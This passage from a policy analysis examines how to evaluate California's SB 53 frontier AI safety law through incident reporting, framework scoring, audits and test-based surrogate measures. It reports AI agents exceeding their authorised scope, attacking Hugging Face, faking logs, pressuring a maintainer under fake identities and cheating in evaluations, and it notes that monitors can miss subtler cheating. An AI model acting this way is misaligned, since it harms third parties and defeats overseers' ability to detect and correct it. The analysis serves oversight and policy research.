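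The report should also describe the corrective action and give a date by which the company will check that it worked. OpenAI's voluntary disclosure left this out. According to Mission Local, the outside investigators it admitted agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were or how well it had fixed the problem. They were also limited to an 18-day period, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May. If corrective actions are on file, an evaluator can see whether the same fault returns, which is about the most direct evidence of whether a company learns from its reports.

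The law also needs to define what counts as one incident. Around 1,200 OpenAI agents found the message board used in the summer's attack and about 700 joined in, so an evaluator could count one incident or 700. The sensible rule is to treat events with the same cause as one incident and record the number of agents in a separate field. Otherwise, a single attack could outnumber all the year's other incidents in the count.

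### Exposure denominators

The figure of 80 losses of control is hard to interpret because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many agent runs produced it. The rate would be one per thousand if there were 80,000 runs, but one per million if there were 80 million. To calculate a rate, an evaluator divides the number of incidents by the amount of activity, which is called the exposure denominator.

The right denominator for an incident rate depends on the danger. For agents that escape control, it could be the number of agent runs or the hours agents worked. For misuse of a public model, the number of users makes more sense. For theft of weights, it could be model-months (one model kept on the company's servers for a month). Agent runs range from a few seconds of web searching to days of hacking practice, so companies should report high-risk tests separately. Otherwise, a company could lower its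 apparent rate by running millions of harmless tasks.

Companies would need to report the denominator for incident rates, such as the number of agent runs, on a fixed schedule, even when they had no incidents. Large developers could add this in a line or two to the summaries of internal-use risk that they already send the state. A company with no incidents should have to say so, because a missing report could also mean that it forgot to file.

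An evaluator who knows the number of runs can put an upper limit on the incident rate even when a company reports no incidents. By the rule of three, if there were none in three million runs, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit is about one per million, provided the company would have noticed every incident. If its monitoring detects only half of them, the limit is about two per million.

### Why reports can double while the danger falls

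The number of reported incidents depends on four things:

reports = exposure × true incident rate × share detected × share of detected incidents reported

A rise in any of them raises the count. More reports may therefore mean that the models have become more dangerous, but they may also mean that people use the models more, that monitoring has improved or that companies have become more candid. The following example uses invented figures for one company:

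| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 10 million | 20 million |
| True near misses per million runs | 20 | 10 |
| True near misses | 200 | 200 |
| Share detected | 50% | 80% |
| Near misses detected | 100 | 160 |
| Share of detected near misses reported | 40% | 50% |
| Reports filed | 40 | 80 |
| Reports per million runs | 4 | 4 |

Reports double even though the true rate of near misses halves. Dividing reports by the number of runs removes the apparent increase but still hides the improvement, because the company detects and reports a larger share of its near misses in the second year. An evaluator therefore needs to know both the number of runs and the share of near misses that the company detected and reported.

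One way to estimate how many near misses go undetected is to compare two independent searches. Suppose automatic monitoring flags 60 near misses, a separate review of the logs finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The review found half of the events that the monitor flagged. If it also found half of all events, there were about 100 in total. The two searches together found 80 different events, so they probably missed about 20. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. It assumes that an event hidden from one search is no harder for the other to find, and an agent that fakes its logs would break that assumption. The true total would then be higher than the estimate. Staff could also stage escapes without warning the monitoring team and count how many the team catches.

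A rising incident count in a public database can be ambiguous. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55 per cent from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which attributes the rise partly to wider deployment. If use of AI systems grew by more than 55 per cent over the same year, recorded incidents per use fell. A separate OECD count recently averaged more than 300 incidents a month, nearly as many as the AI Incident Database recorded in a year. The gap shows how much a total depends on what the compilers count and where they look.

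A falling count is just as hard to interpret. If California fined a company over an incident the company had reported, companies might report fewer incidents the next year, either because they had become safer or because their lawyers had advised them to report less.

### What aviation learned about reporting

American aviation began collecting near-miss reports nationally after a crash that a shared report might have prevented. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no national system for passing the warning to other airlines.

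The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to the body that could suspend their licences. Since 1976, NASA has collected the reports instead and removed names and other identifying details. The FAA generally does not fine pilots or suspend their licences for unintentional violations they report within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

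In 2001, Denmark's parliament made it an offence not to report aviation incidents, while keeping reports confidential and largely protecting those who made them from punishment. In the first year Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, received 980 reports, compared with 15 the year before, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). Recorded losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. The network attributed the rise mainly to earlier under-reporting, which would mean that the roughly threefold increase overstates any change in the risk of flying over Denmark.

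NASA cautions that voluntary reports cannot show how often a problem occurs, because nobody knows what share of pilots report it. An airline with many reports might be unsafe, or it might report candidly and fix problems early. Aviation researchers can check reports against radar tracks, flight recorders and official accident records. In AI, the company that files a report usually also holds the logs, and serious accidents are too rare to check reports against. Regulators can therefore learn more from near-miss reports about what goes wrong than about how often it does, unless someone independent can examine the logs.

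Aviation's protection from punishment doesn't transfer easily to AI either. It mostly protects individuals who made honest mistakes and gained nothing by them, whereas an AI company may save time and money by running dangerous tests with weak safeguards. If reporting an incident gave the company immunity, it could file the report and carry on as before. But using reports against companies can discourage reporting. Other companies will have noticed that OpenAI allegedly told the attorney general about more than 80 losses of control, and that the figure then appeared in his lawsuit.

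SB 53 does not bar the state from using an incident report against the company that filed it. A legislature could prohibit the attorney general from seeking a penalty based only on a timely and honest report, while still allowing penalties based on evidence obtained elsewhere. Failing to report would remain punishable, as it is for large developers now, and the protection would not cover reckless testing or a company's failure to follow its own framework. Some companies would escape penalties they deserved, but for an evaluator, the fuller record would probably justify that.

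### Deadlines and triggers compared

New York and Illinois have shortened SB 53's reporting deadline but kept its definition of a critical safety incident. In the European Union, the voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines that vary by type of serious incident. California's November 2026 proposals, which followed an executive order by Governor Gavin Newsom, would change the deadline and the trigger.

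| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | Four kinds of incident, three of which require injury or a catastrophe | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | The same four kinds | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
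| | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days |
| | Deaths | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California's November 2026 proposal | A wider range of incidents, for legislators to define | 48 hours |

For evaluation, which incidents must be reported matters much more than how quickly. On California's reading of SB 53, neither a 48-hour deadline nor New York's 72-hour deadline would have produced a report on the Hugging Face attack. The European code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches could plausibly have covered the attack, because that category doesn't require an injury. However, the code applies only to companies that have signed it, and lawyers could dispute how it treats an attack by a model not yet on sale.

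CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, reports the proposed 48-hour limit and an expansion of incident reporting, but gives no exact list of new triggers. In his September order, Newsom asked for ways to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent attacks, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The proposals are not binding and need legislation, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. If legislators write "loss of control" into the trigger without defining it, companies will argue about that phrase instead of "deceptive techniques".

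A short deadline helps officials respond to an emergency, but the resulting reports can be poor evidence. After 48 hours, a company may know that an agent escaped but very little about why. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack in July, and outside investigators did not report their findings about faked logs until late August. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice where fast reporting would interfere with containing the damage, followed by a fuller report once the event is over. SB 53 makes later amendments optional, so a drafter should require a follow-up report by a set date, perhaps 60 days after the first notice.

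### The objection about cost and hypothetical risks

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed SB 53, arguing that it would make developers spend significant time and money on "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms" (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety*, 2025). The objection would be stronger against near-miss reporting, which by definition concerns harm that did not happen. Filling in reports also takes time that engineers could spend fixing the fault.

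The events of 2026 have weakened the claim about hypothetical risks. Hugging Face was a real victim, and OpenAI itself has asked for a wider law. Ziosi and colleagues expect incidents in which models gain unauthorised access to become more frequent and more consequential. All this shows that companies have real events to report, though not that a catastrophe is likely.

The present duty also takes very little work to meet. A report has four items, and a California Assembly committee analysis called SB 53's approach "very light-touch". Fuller reports would take more work, but not much for the largest developers. If each of the 80 alleged losses of control took 40 hours to write up, all of them would take 3,200 hours, or roughly two people working full time for a year.

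Reporting would become a serious burden if the trigger were so wide that companies had to write up thousands of minor events and officials had to read them. The severity scale can prevent this by having companies report serious near misses individually and give only quarterly totals for the rest. Arnold and Llerena likewise favour periodic reports for many events, with more onerous disclosures only for narrower categories.

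A harder problem is that a company can avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report depends on a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, companies gain by doing it badly or skipping it. Monitoring creates the same incentive. A company that reviews every agent's logs will find more near misses than one that reviews a tenth of them, so it will look worse when totals are compared. A legislature could set a minimum level of monitoring for high-risk tests and require each company to report what share of its agent runs it reviewed, so that a company would get no credit for a low count if it had reviewed hardly any runs.

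## Evidence that companies write better plans and follow them

Process measures record what a company does under the law, such as whether it ran the tests it promised, rather than how dangerous its models are. They provide some of the quickest evidence about a safety plan law because companies release models and revise plans far more often than serious incidents occur. To interpret them, an evaluator has to ask separately whether a company has a plan, whether the plan is specific enough to check, and whether the company follows it.

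### Existence, specificity and adherence

An evaluator can measure existence by counting the plans. To measure specificity, the evaluator can list every commitment in a plan and calculate the share that someone with access to the company's records could mark as kept or broken. To measure adherence, the evaluator takes the checkable commitments that came due during the year and calculates the share that the company kept. A promise to pause after a dangerous test result comes due only if a test produces one, so it doesn't belong in the adherence rate in other years.

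Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, give examples of both kinds of commitment. Of the 12 companies they studied, only Anthropic described in detail a role like an executive risk officer. An evaluator can check whether Anthropic kept this commitment by asking who held the post, from what date, and which decisions that person signed. But most of the companies wrote "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps such as pausing development, and a company that says only that it may consider a pause keeps that commitment whether or not it pauses.

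Some commitments can be checked under one interpretation but not under another. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it classed as "high" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards for such models, to prevent behaviour such as deception or sabotage of safety research. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and so broken SB 53. OpenAI denied this, saying that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that this model had not shown that ability.

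Outsiders can easily check the commitment as the Midas Project reads it, because OpenAI announced the risk rating itself and either had the safeguards in place or didn't. But they can hardly check it as OpenAI reads it, because the company says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests and expert judgment. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the model's safety report. An evaluator who compared only successive versions of the framework would have missed that clarification.

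### The voluntary baseline

Stelling and colleagues count 12 companies that published frameworks after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, so a count of frameworks in 2027 will mostly reflect what companies did before SB 53. In AGORA's copy of the statute, the finding that acknowledges these voluntary frameworks also states that not all developers' reporting was "consistent and sufficient", which suggests that legislators were more worried about the content of frameworks than their number.

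An unchanged count could also hide a real effect, since companies can withdraw a voluntary plan. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development. Without SB 53, some companies might have dropped their whole frameworks as competition grew. The count would be the same whether the law prevented this or the companies never meant to drop them.

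The baseline date matters too, because companies could have revised their plans in anticipation of SB 53 from July 2025, when Wiener expanded the bill. The European Union's rules for the most capable models took effect that August. An evaluator should collect at least three dated copies of each company's plan: the last one before July 2025, the last one before 1 January 2026, and the one in force a year later. An improvement between the first two copies could reflect either law or something else.

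### Scoring old and new plans blind

A researcher who knows which plans came after the law may read them more generously, or more harshly. Blind scoring reduces this bias, and it could work as follows:

1. The researchers publish a rubric before they read the new plans. It states what earns each score and gives no credit for merely repeating SB 53's vocabulary.
2. An assistant removes company names, dates and references to the law, then cuts the plans into passages by topic and shuffles them.
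3. Two raters score every passage independently and guess whether it dates from before or after the law.
4. The researchers report how often the raters agreed and how often their guesses were right, and only then match the scores to the dates.

The blinding won't be perfect, because experts will recognise one company's names for its risk levels. If raters guess the period correctly about half the time, the blinding worked, but if they are right 90 per cent of the time, the scores are less trustworthy.

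Raw agreement can overstate how reliable raters are, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two raters agree on 80 per cent of passages and chance alone would give 50 per cent, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A kappa near zero would mean that the rubric was too loose to measure anything.

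The SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues is a good starting point for a baseline. It appeared in December 2025, after SB 53 was signed but before it took effect. The researchers scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they published a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

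| Part of the framework | Median score | Score if a company matched the best peer on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Whole framework | 18% | 54% |

Overall scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. It draws on industries where, as the researchers acknowledge, risk management is more established than it is in AI. The right-hand column is more useful for judging a law, because it sets a target for each criterion that companies have already shown to be feasible.

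Stelling and colleagues warn that they scored whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that the scoring involved subjective judgment. Their executive summary gives no figure for agreement between raters. Anyone can check a single score against the published reasoning, but a later team might apply the same criteria more or less strictly. If the median rose from 18 to 23 per cent in 2027, the increase could come from the new raters rather than from better plans. Having the same people score the old and new plans together would address this problem.

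Which scores rise would also help show whether the law caused the improvement. SB 53 requires companies to describe the internal governance that ensures they carry out their plans. The SaferAI team found large gaps in this area, with 7 of the 12 companies scoring zero on internal audit. Most also scored near zero on how they look for previously unknown kinds of risk, which the law doesn't require them to describe. If governance scores rose while scores on unknown risks stayed flat, the law would be a plausible cause. If both rose equally, the cause would more likely be something broader, such as better research or the events of summer 2026.

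### Why a penalty may reward vague plans

SB 53 sets no standard for how precise a framework must be, so a company can avoid most of the legal risk of a precise commitment by making a vague one instead. Suppose a company has 30 checkable commitments due in one year and keeps 24 of them, for an adherence rate of 80 per cent. Its lawyers then rewrite 20 of the 30 as aspirations. The next year the company keeps all ten that remain and scores 100 per cent, although it has kept 14 fewer checkable commitments than the year before.

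Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, shows how a change of wording can make a breach harder to establish. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. To establish a breach of the old pledge, an evaluator had to show that the safeguards were inadequate and that Anthropic continued development. The evaluator would now also have to show that Anthropic had a significant lead, which depends on rivals' unreleased models and on what counts as "significant".

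This doesn't show that SB 53 caused the change. Competition explains it at least as well, and Stelling and colleagues had already found commitments weakening before the law took effect. Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A company with two documents can make its bolder promises in the voluntary one, where breaking them is not in itself a breach of the duty to comply. Evaluators should score both documents, or they may conclude that a company dropped a promise when it only moved it from one to the other.

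There are also good reasons to expect SB 53 to discourage companies from weakening their plans. A company must publish and justify any material change to its framework, so it can't weaken the framework quietly. Stelling and colleagues noted that, before the law, outsiders without change logs or justifications could not easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening. They also cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. The maximum fine of $1 million is small for these companies, so avoiding one may not be worth the bad press from weakening a plan.

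Which effect is stronger is an empirical question, and several kinds of data would help answer it:

- If fear of penalties makes plans vaguer, specificity should fall more in the binding framework than in the same company's voluntary policies. If competition is the cause, it should fall in both.
- If companies are responding to legal risk, they should soften the clauses that critics have accused them or their rivals of breaking. OpenAI's clause on high-risk cyber models is an obvious one to watch.
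- If reputation keeps plans strong, companies should restore some commitments after public criticism, and the justifications they publish should give reasons that an outsider can test.

Legislators can reduce the incentive to write vague plans now, without waiting for the answer. They could require companies to make at least one commitment on each framework topic that specifies what triggers it, what the company will then do, by when, and who is responsible. They could also tell courts to read ambiguous wording against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts. That rule alone might lead companies to promise less, so it would need to be combined with the required commitments. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues, treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice that California still has to make in implementing SB 53.

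### What independent audits add

Outsiders can score a published plan, but they usually can't see whether staff follow it. An auditor with access to a company's records can check whether a safety test was done before the release it was supposed to precede, or count how often managers approved an exception. SB 53 doesn't require such an audit. According to the California Assembly analysis, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, to address opponents' concerns. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rates the law's alignment with its accountability principle as "vague", the second-lowest of four levels, partly because the law doesn't mandate audits.

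California's newer laws deal mainly with the supply of auditors, whereas Illinois creates a duty to hire one.

| Law | What it does about audits | Must a large frontier developer have one? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Requires disclosure of how the company uses outside assessors | No |
| California, SB 813 | Sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems | Apparently not |
| California, AB 1405 | Creates a registry of auditors | Apparently not |
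| Illinois, SB 315 | Requires a yearly compliance audit and a published report with redactions | Yes, from 2028 |

In November 2026, a panel of experts convened by Newsom recommended that California mandate independent audits of AI models, according to CalMatters. This suggests that neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 already requires such audits of every large developer. Newsom has meanwhile brought forward the start of the registry and the standards for auditors.

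An audit of compliance has the same weakness as a penalty for breach. If the plan is empty, an honest auditor will find that the company followed it. Even a clean report on a good plan can be hard to compare with another, because one auditor may have read thousands of test logs while another interviewed three managers. To make findings comparable across companies and years, a legislature could require auditors to record, for every commitment:

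- its exact wording, the version of the plan it comes from, and a reference number that stays the same from year to year;
- whether it came due, and how many times;
- the evidence that the auditor examined, and how the auditor chose the sample;
- the result, marked as kept, broken or impossible to determine;
- any exceptions, who approved them and why;
- any records or staff that the company refused to make available;
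- the correction for each breach, and the date on which someone checked it.

Commitments that a company deletes should stay on the list, marked as withdrawn. Otherwise the 20 promises in the earlier example would disappear from it, and the company would appear to have improved.

Auditors can't check everything, so the strength of their findings depends on the sample size. If an auditor examines 30 randomly chosen occasions on which a test was due and finds that the company ran the test each time, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of skipped tests at about 10 per cent. With 300 occasions, the limit falls to about 1 per cent. Readers can't tell these two cases apart if the report says only "no exceptions found".

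Auditors also depend on the companies they audit. Rif Saurous of METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. An auditor that criticizes a company may lose the next contract. Companies can also limit what auditors examine, as happened in the Hugging Face investigation.

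Newsom's panel proposed that the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those who lack independence or expertise. It also suggested that officials consider assigning auditors, so that companies no longer choose their own. That would remove the most direct pressure on auditors, but the same few people may still move between companies, auditors and the state. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third the Office of Emergency Services. These moves suggest that a strict ban on changing jobs in this way could leave the state short of competent auditors, though they are not evidence of bias. A waiting period before auditors may join a company they have audited, with some repeat audits by a second firm, would be easier to sustain.

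### What enforcement has revealed so far

Enforcement can produce evidence that companies would never publish, but SB 53's penalty has not yet publicly produced any. After the Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI in February 2026, the Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Outsiders can't tell whether the state cleared OpenAI, is still investigating or never investigated. An absence of penalties is poor evidence of compliance, because the number of penalties depends on how many breaches the state detects and chooses to pursue, as well as how many occur.

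The case would also test how much an ambiguous framework protects a company. SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, but its duty to comply with the framework has no such exception. OpenAI could sincerely believe that it complied and still have broken the law, if a court preferred the Midas Project's reading of the framework.

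California's November suit against OpenAI names laws other than SB 53. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, where the Unfair Competition Law begins, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, on public nuisance. SB 53's duties begin at section 22757.10 of the Business and Professions Code. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the state describing its purpose as enforcing consumer protection laws and abating the nuisance.

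SB 53 is therefore not one of the suit's two named claims, but it could still matter indirectly. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, so the state can use it to pursue breaches of other statutes. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". This resembles a breach of SB 53's central duty, but that duty is to follow the company's published framework, not every internal policy. The opening paragraphs of the complaint don't mention SB 53, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

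The state may have chosen these claims for remedies other than fines. It is seeking court orders that could change how OpenAI tests its models, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. The fines are modest, at up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the fines would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court could also count differently, such as by the number of misleading statements.

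The dispute over documents is more revealing for an evaluator. The Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI in September. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the office several times, as Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. If the state's account is right, even an investigator with subpoena power couldn't quickly establish what had happened. SB 53 makes companies keep the unredacted text of published documents for five years, but not the test logs and approvals behind them. A drafter could extend the duty to these records and require companies to produce them by a fixed deadline when the state asks.

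The suit may still provide some of the missing information. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". Myrow adds that this depends on the case not settling before trial. A legislature could make a settlement less likely to hide the facts by requiring any settlement over a developer's safety practices to come with a public statement of the agreed facts, including which commitments the company broke and for how long.

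## Intermediate AI measures as surrogates for catastrophic risk

A company can keep every promise in its safety plan while its models become more dangerous, so an evaluator also needs to measure the risk. Nobody can observe that risk directly, so the evaluator has to use a surrogate, an intermediate measure that replaces an outcome too rare or too late to observe. Doctors use blood pressure as a surrogate for strokes. For frontier AI, candidate surrogates include how often agents break the rules in tests and how long an expert needs to get past a model's safeguards. A law could change these measures within months, but that would reduce the risk of catastrophe only if the measure and the risk are linked in the right way.

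### What makes a surrogate valid

The American biostatistician Ross Prentice set out the standard conditions for a surrogate in 1989. Applied to a safety plan law, they are:

1. The law changes the measure.
2. The measure predicts catastrophe.
3. The law's whole effect on catastrophe runs through the measure.

The third condition can be written as P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S), where Z is whether the law is in force, S is the value of the surrogate, and T is whether a catastrophe happens. Under this condition, an evaluator who knows the surrogate's value can't predict catastrophe any better by also knowing whether the law is in force. Statisticians often also require that the intervention change the outcome itself, but whether a safety plan law does so is what the evaluator is trying to find out.

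Suppose a law leads a company to halve the rate at which its agents break rules in tests, and that better-behaved agents are less likely to cause a catastrophe. If the company achieved the reduction by moving staff away from biosecurity, the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic may have gone up. The first two conditions hold, but the third fails because the law also affected catastrophic risk through the staffing change, not only through the agents' behavior.

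The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), a drug trial in the late 1980s, showed how much harm this mistake can do. Heart attack survivors whose hearts produce frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. CAST tested whether this saved lives. The researchers enrolled patients only after a drug had suppressed their extra beats, then randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

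The surrogate, a count of extra heartbeats, did predict death in untreated patients, and the drugs changed it. But the drugs probably also provoked fatal heart rhythms, which the count didn't capture. A safety plan law could go wrong in a similar way. If it pressured companies to show few violations, they might train models in ways that taught the models to hide violations. Scores would then improve while the danger grew.

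### What can stand in for direct validation

An evaluator can test the first condition by comparing developers or periods with and without the law. Testing the second requires checking whether catastrophes happen more often where the measure is worse. Testing the third requires catastrophes both with and without the law, at the same value of the measure, and waiting for enough of them would take millennia. Medical researchers can also collect trials of many treatments and check whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also saved the most lives, but there is no comparable set of AI laws and catastrophes.

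If legislators insisted on full validation, they would therefore have no surrogates to use. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" in AI policy generally: acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends drawing on case comparisons, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing. An evaluator has three partial substitutes for validating a surrogate directly: a causal argument, evidence that the surrogate predicts lesser harms, and structured expert judgement.

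A causal argument traces each step from the measure to the outcome. For example, a thief must copy a model's weights, run them and remove any remaining safeguards before using the model to cause harm. If good security stops the copying, the later steps can't follow. Investigators can test some of these steps separately. But a plausible causal argument can be wrong, as it was for the doctors who prescribed the drugs in CAST. An evaluator should therefore also list ways the law could raise the risk without affecting the measure, and look for evidence of each.

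A more empirical check is to compare test results with lesser harms. If the developers whose agents misbehave most in tests also have the most real break-ins by their agents, the tests predict actual harm. The evaluator should publish its predictions before the incidents happen, to avoid picking the measure that fits best afterwards. The check works only where the lesser harm and the catastrophe have similar causes. A test that predicts break-ins by agents may be useless for predicting whether a terrorist will get help with a pathogen from an AI model.

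In structured expert judgement, each expert privately estimates how much the yearly chance of a catastrophe would change if, say, the measure halved. The organisers give more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers, and publish the range of estimates as well as the average. The procedure makes the experts' beliefs explicit and comparable, but it doesn't produce new data, and experts who have read the same papers may make the same mistakes.

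Even a measure that passes all three checks wouldn't meet Prentice's conditions. An evaluator could report that the measure had improved and that there were good reasons to think the improvement mattered for catastrophic risk, but not that halving the measure had halved the risk.

### Unauthorised actions in agent tests

This measure is the share of test runs in which an agent does something outside the limits the tester set. It bears most directly on unsupervised cyberattacks and loss of control.

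The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, made an unplanned measurement of this kind in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which seven models tried to get through simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

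Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. The other nine affected runs must therefore have been Mythos 5's, which means 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent) were affected, compared with 1 of Sol's 35 (3 per cent).

Those rates look more precise than they are. One agent left accounts and other material online that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't independent. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. OpenAI points out in its account that AISI hadn't told the agents how they could and couldn't use the open internet. A test used to evaluate a law would need explicit limits, solvable tasks and runs that can't affect one another, or it would partly measure the testers' mistakes.

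A separate AISI study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, used a common set of tasks that required models to find a hidden string in a simulated environment. An automated monitor reviewed each run for cheating, defined as reaching a goal through an action that is out of scope or explicitly forbidden. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), AISI ran 475 tests on each of five models. All five attempted to cheat. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports a rate of 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports 14.1 per cent for the older GPT-5.4. With 475 runs each, chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

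AISI found that cheating did not clearly rise or fall with capability, and concluded that training methods substantially affect it. This is encouraging for an evaluator because a law can influence how companies train and test their models. But AISI treats its rates as lower bounds, since the monitor may miss some cheating. If newer models cheat more subtly, the monitor could miss more of it, making them look better behaved than they are.

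### Separating capability from safety practice

AISI later built a simulation resembling the summer's incidents and tested GPT-6 Astra in it before OpenAI released the model in September. The simulation contained no live systems, and AISI again switched off the filters against hacking. Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

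OpenAI released Sol and Astra under the same law, so a change in the law can't explain that rise, though an evaluator might take it as a sign that SB 53 is failing. The models also differ greatly in ability. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that success on its easy tasks in attacking real software and hardware rose from 14 per cent with Sol to 63 per cent with Astra. On AISI's hardest simulated network, Sol never succeeded, while Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

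Capability is therefore a confounder, a second cause that changes at the same time as the one under study. To complete an attack, a model has to attempt it and be able to finish it:

share of runs with a completed attack = share with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

As an invented example, suppose both models attempted an attack in 30 per cent of runs, and Sol completed 21 per cent of its attempts and Astra 97 per cent. Sol would then complete an attack in about 6 per cent of runs and Astra in about 29 per cent, close to what AISI measured, even though the models were equally inclined to break the rules. But AISI found that Astra also carried out unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate, so its ability to complete attacks is probably not the whole explanation. Testers should report attempts and completed attacks separately.

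Greater capability can also lower the rate of cheating. AISI suspects that models are more likely to break rules when a task is nearly impossible, so a stronger model that can solve the task honestly may cheat less. If testers used the same tasks for five years, cheating might fall because the tasks had become easy. Testers could guard against this by including some tasks that no model can complete within the rules.

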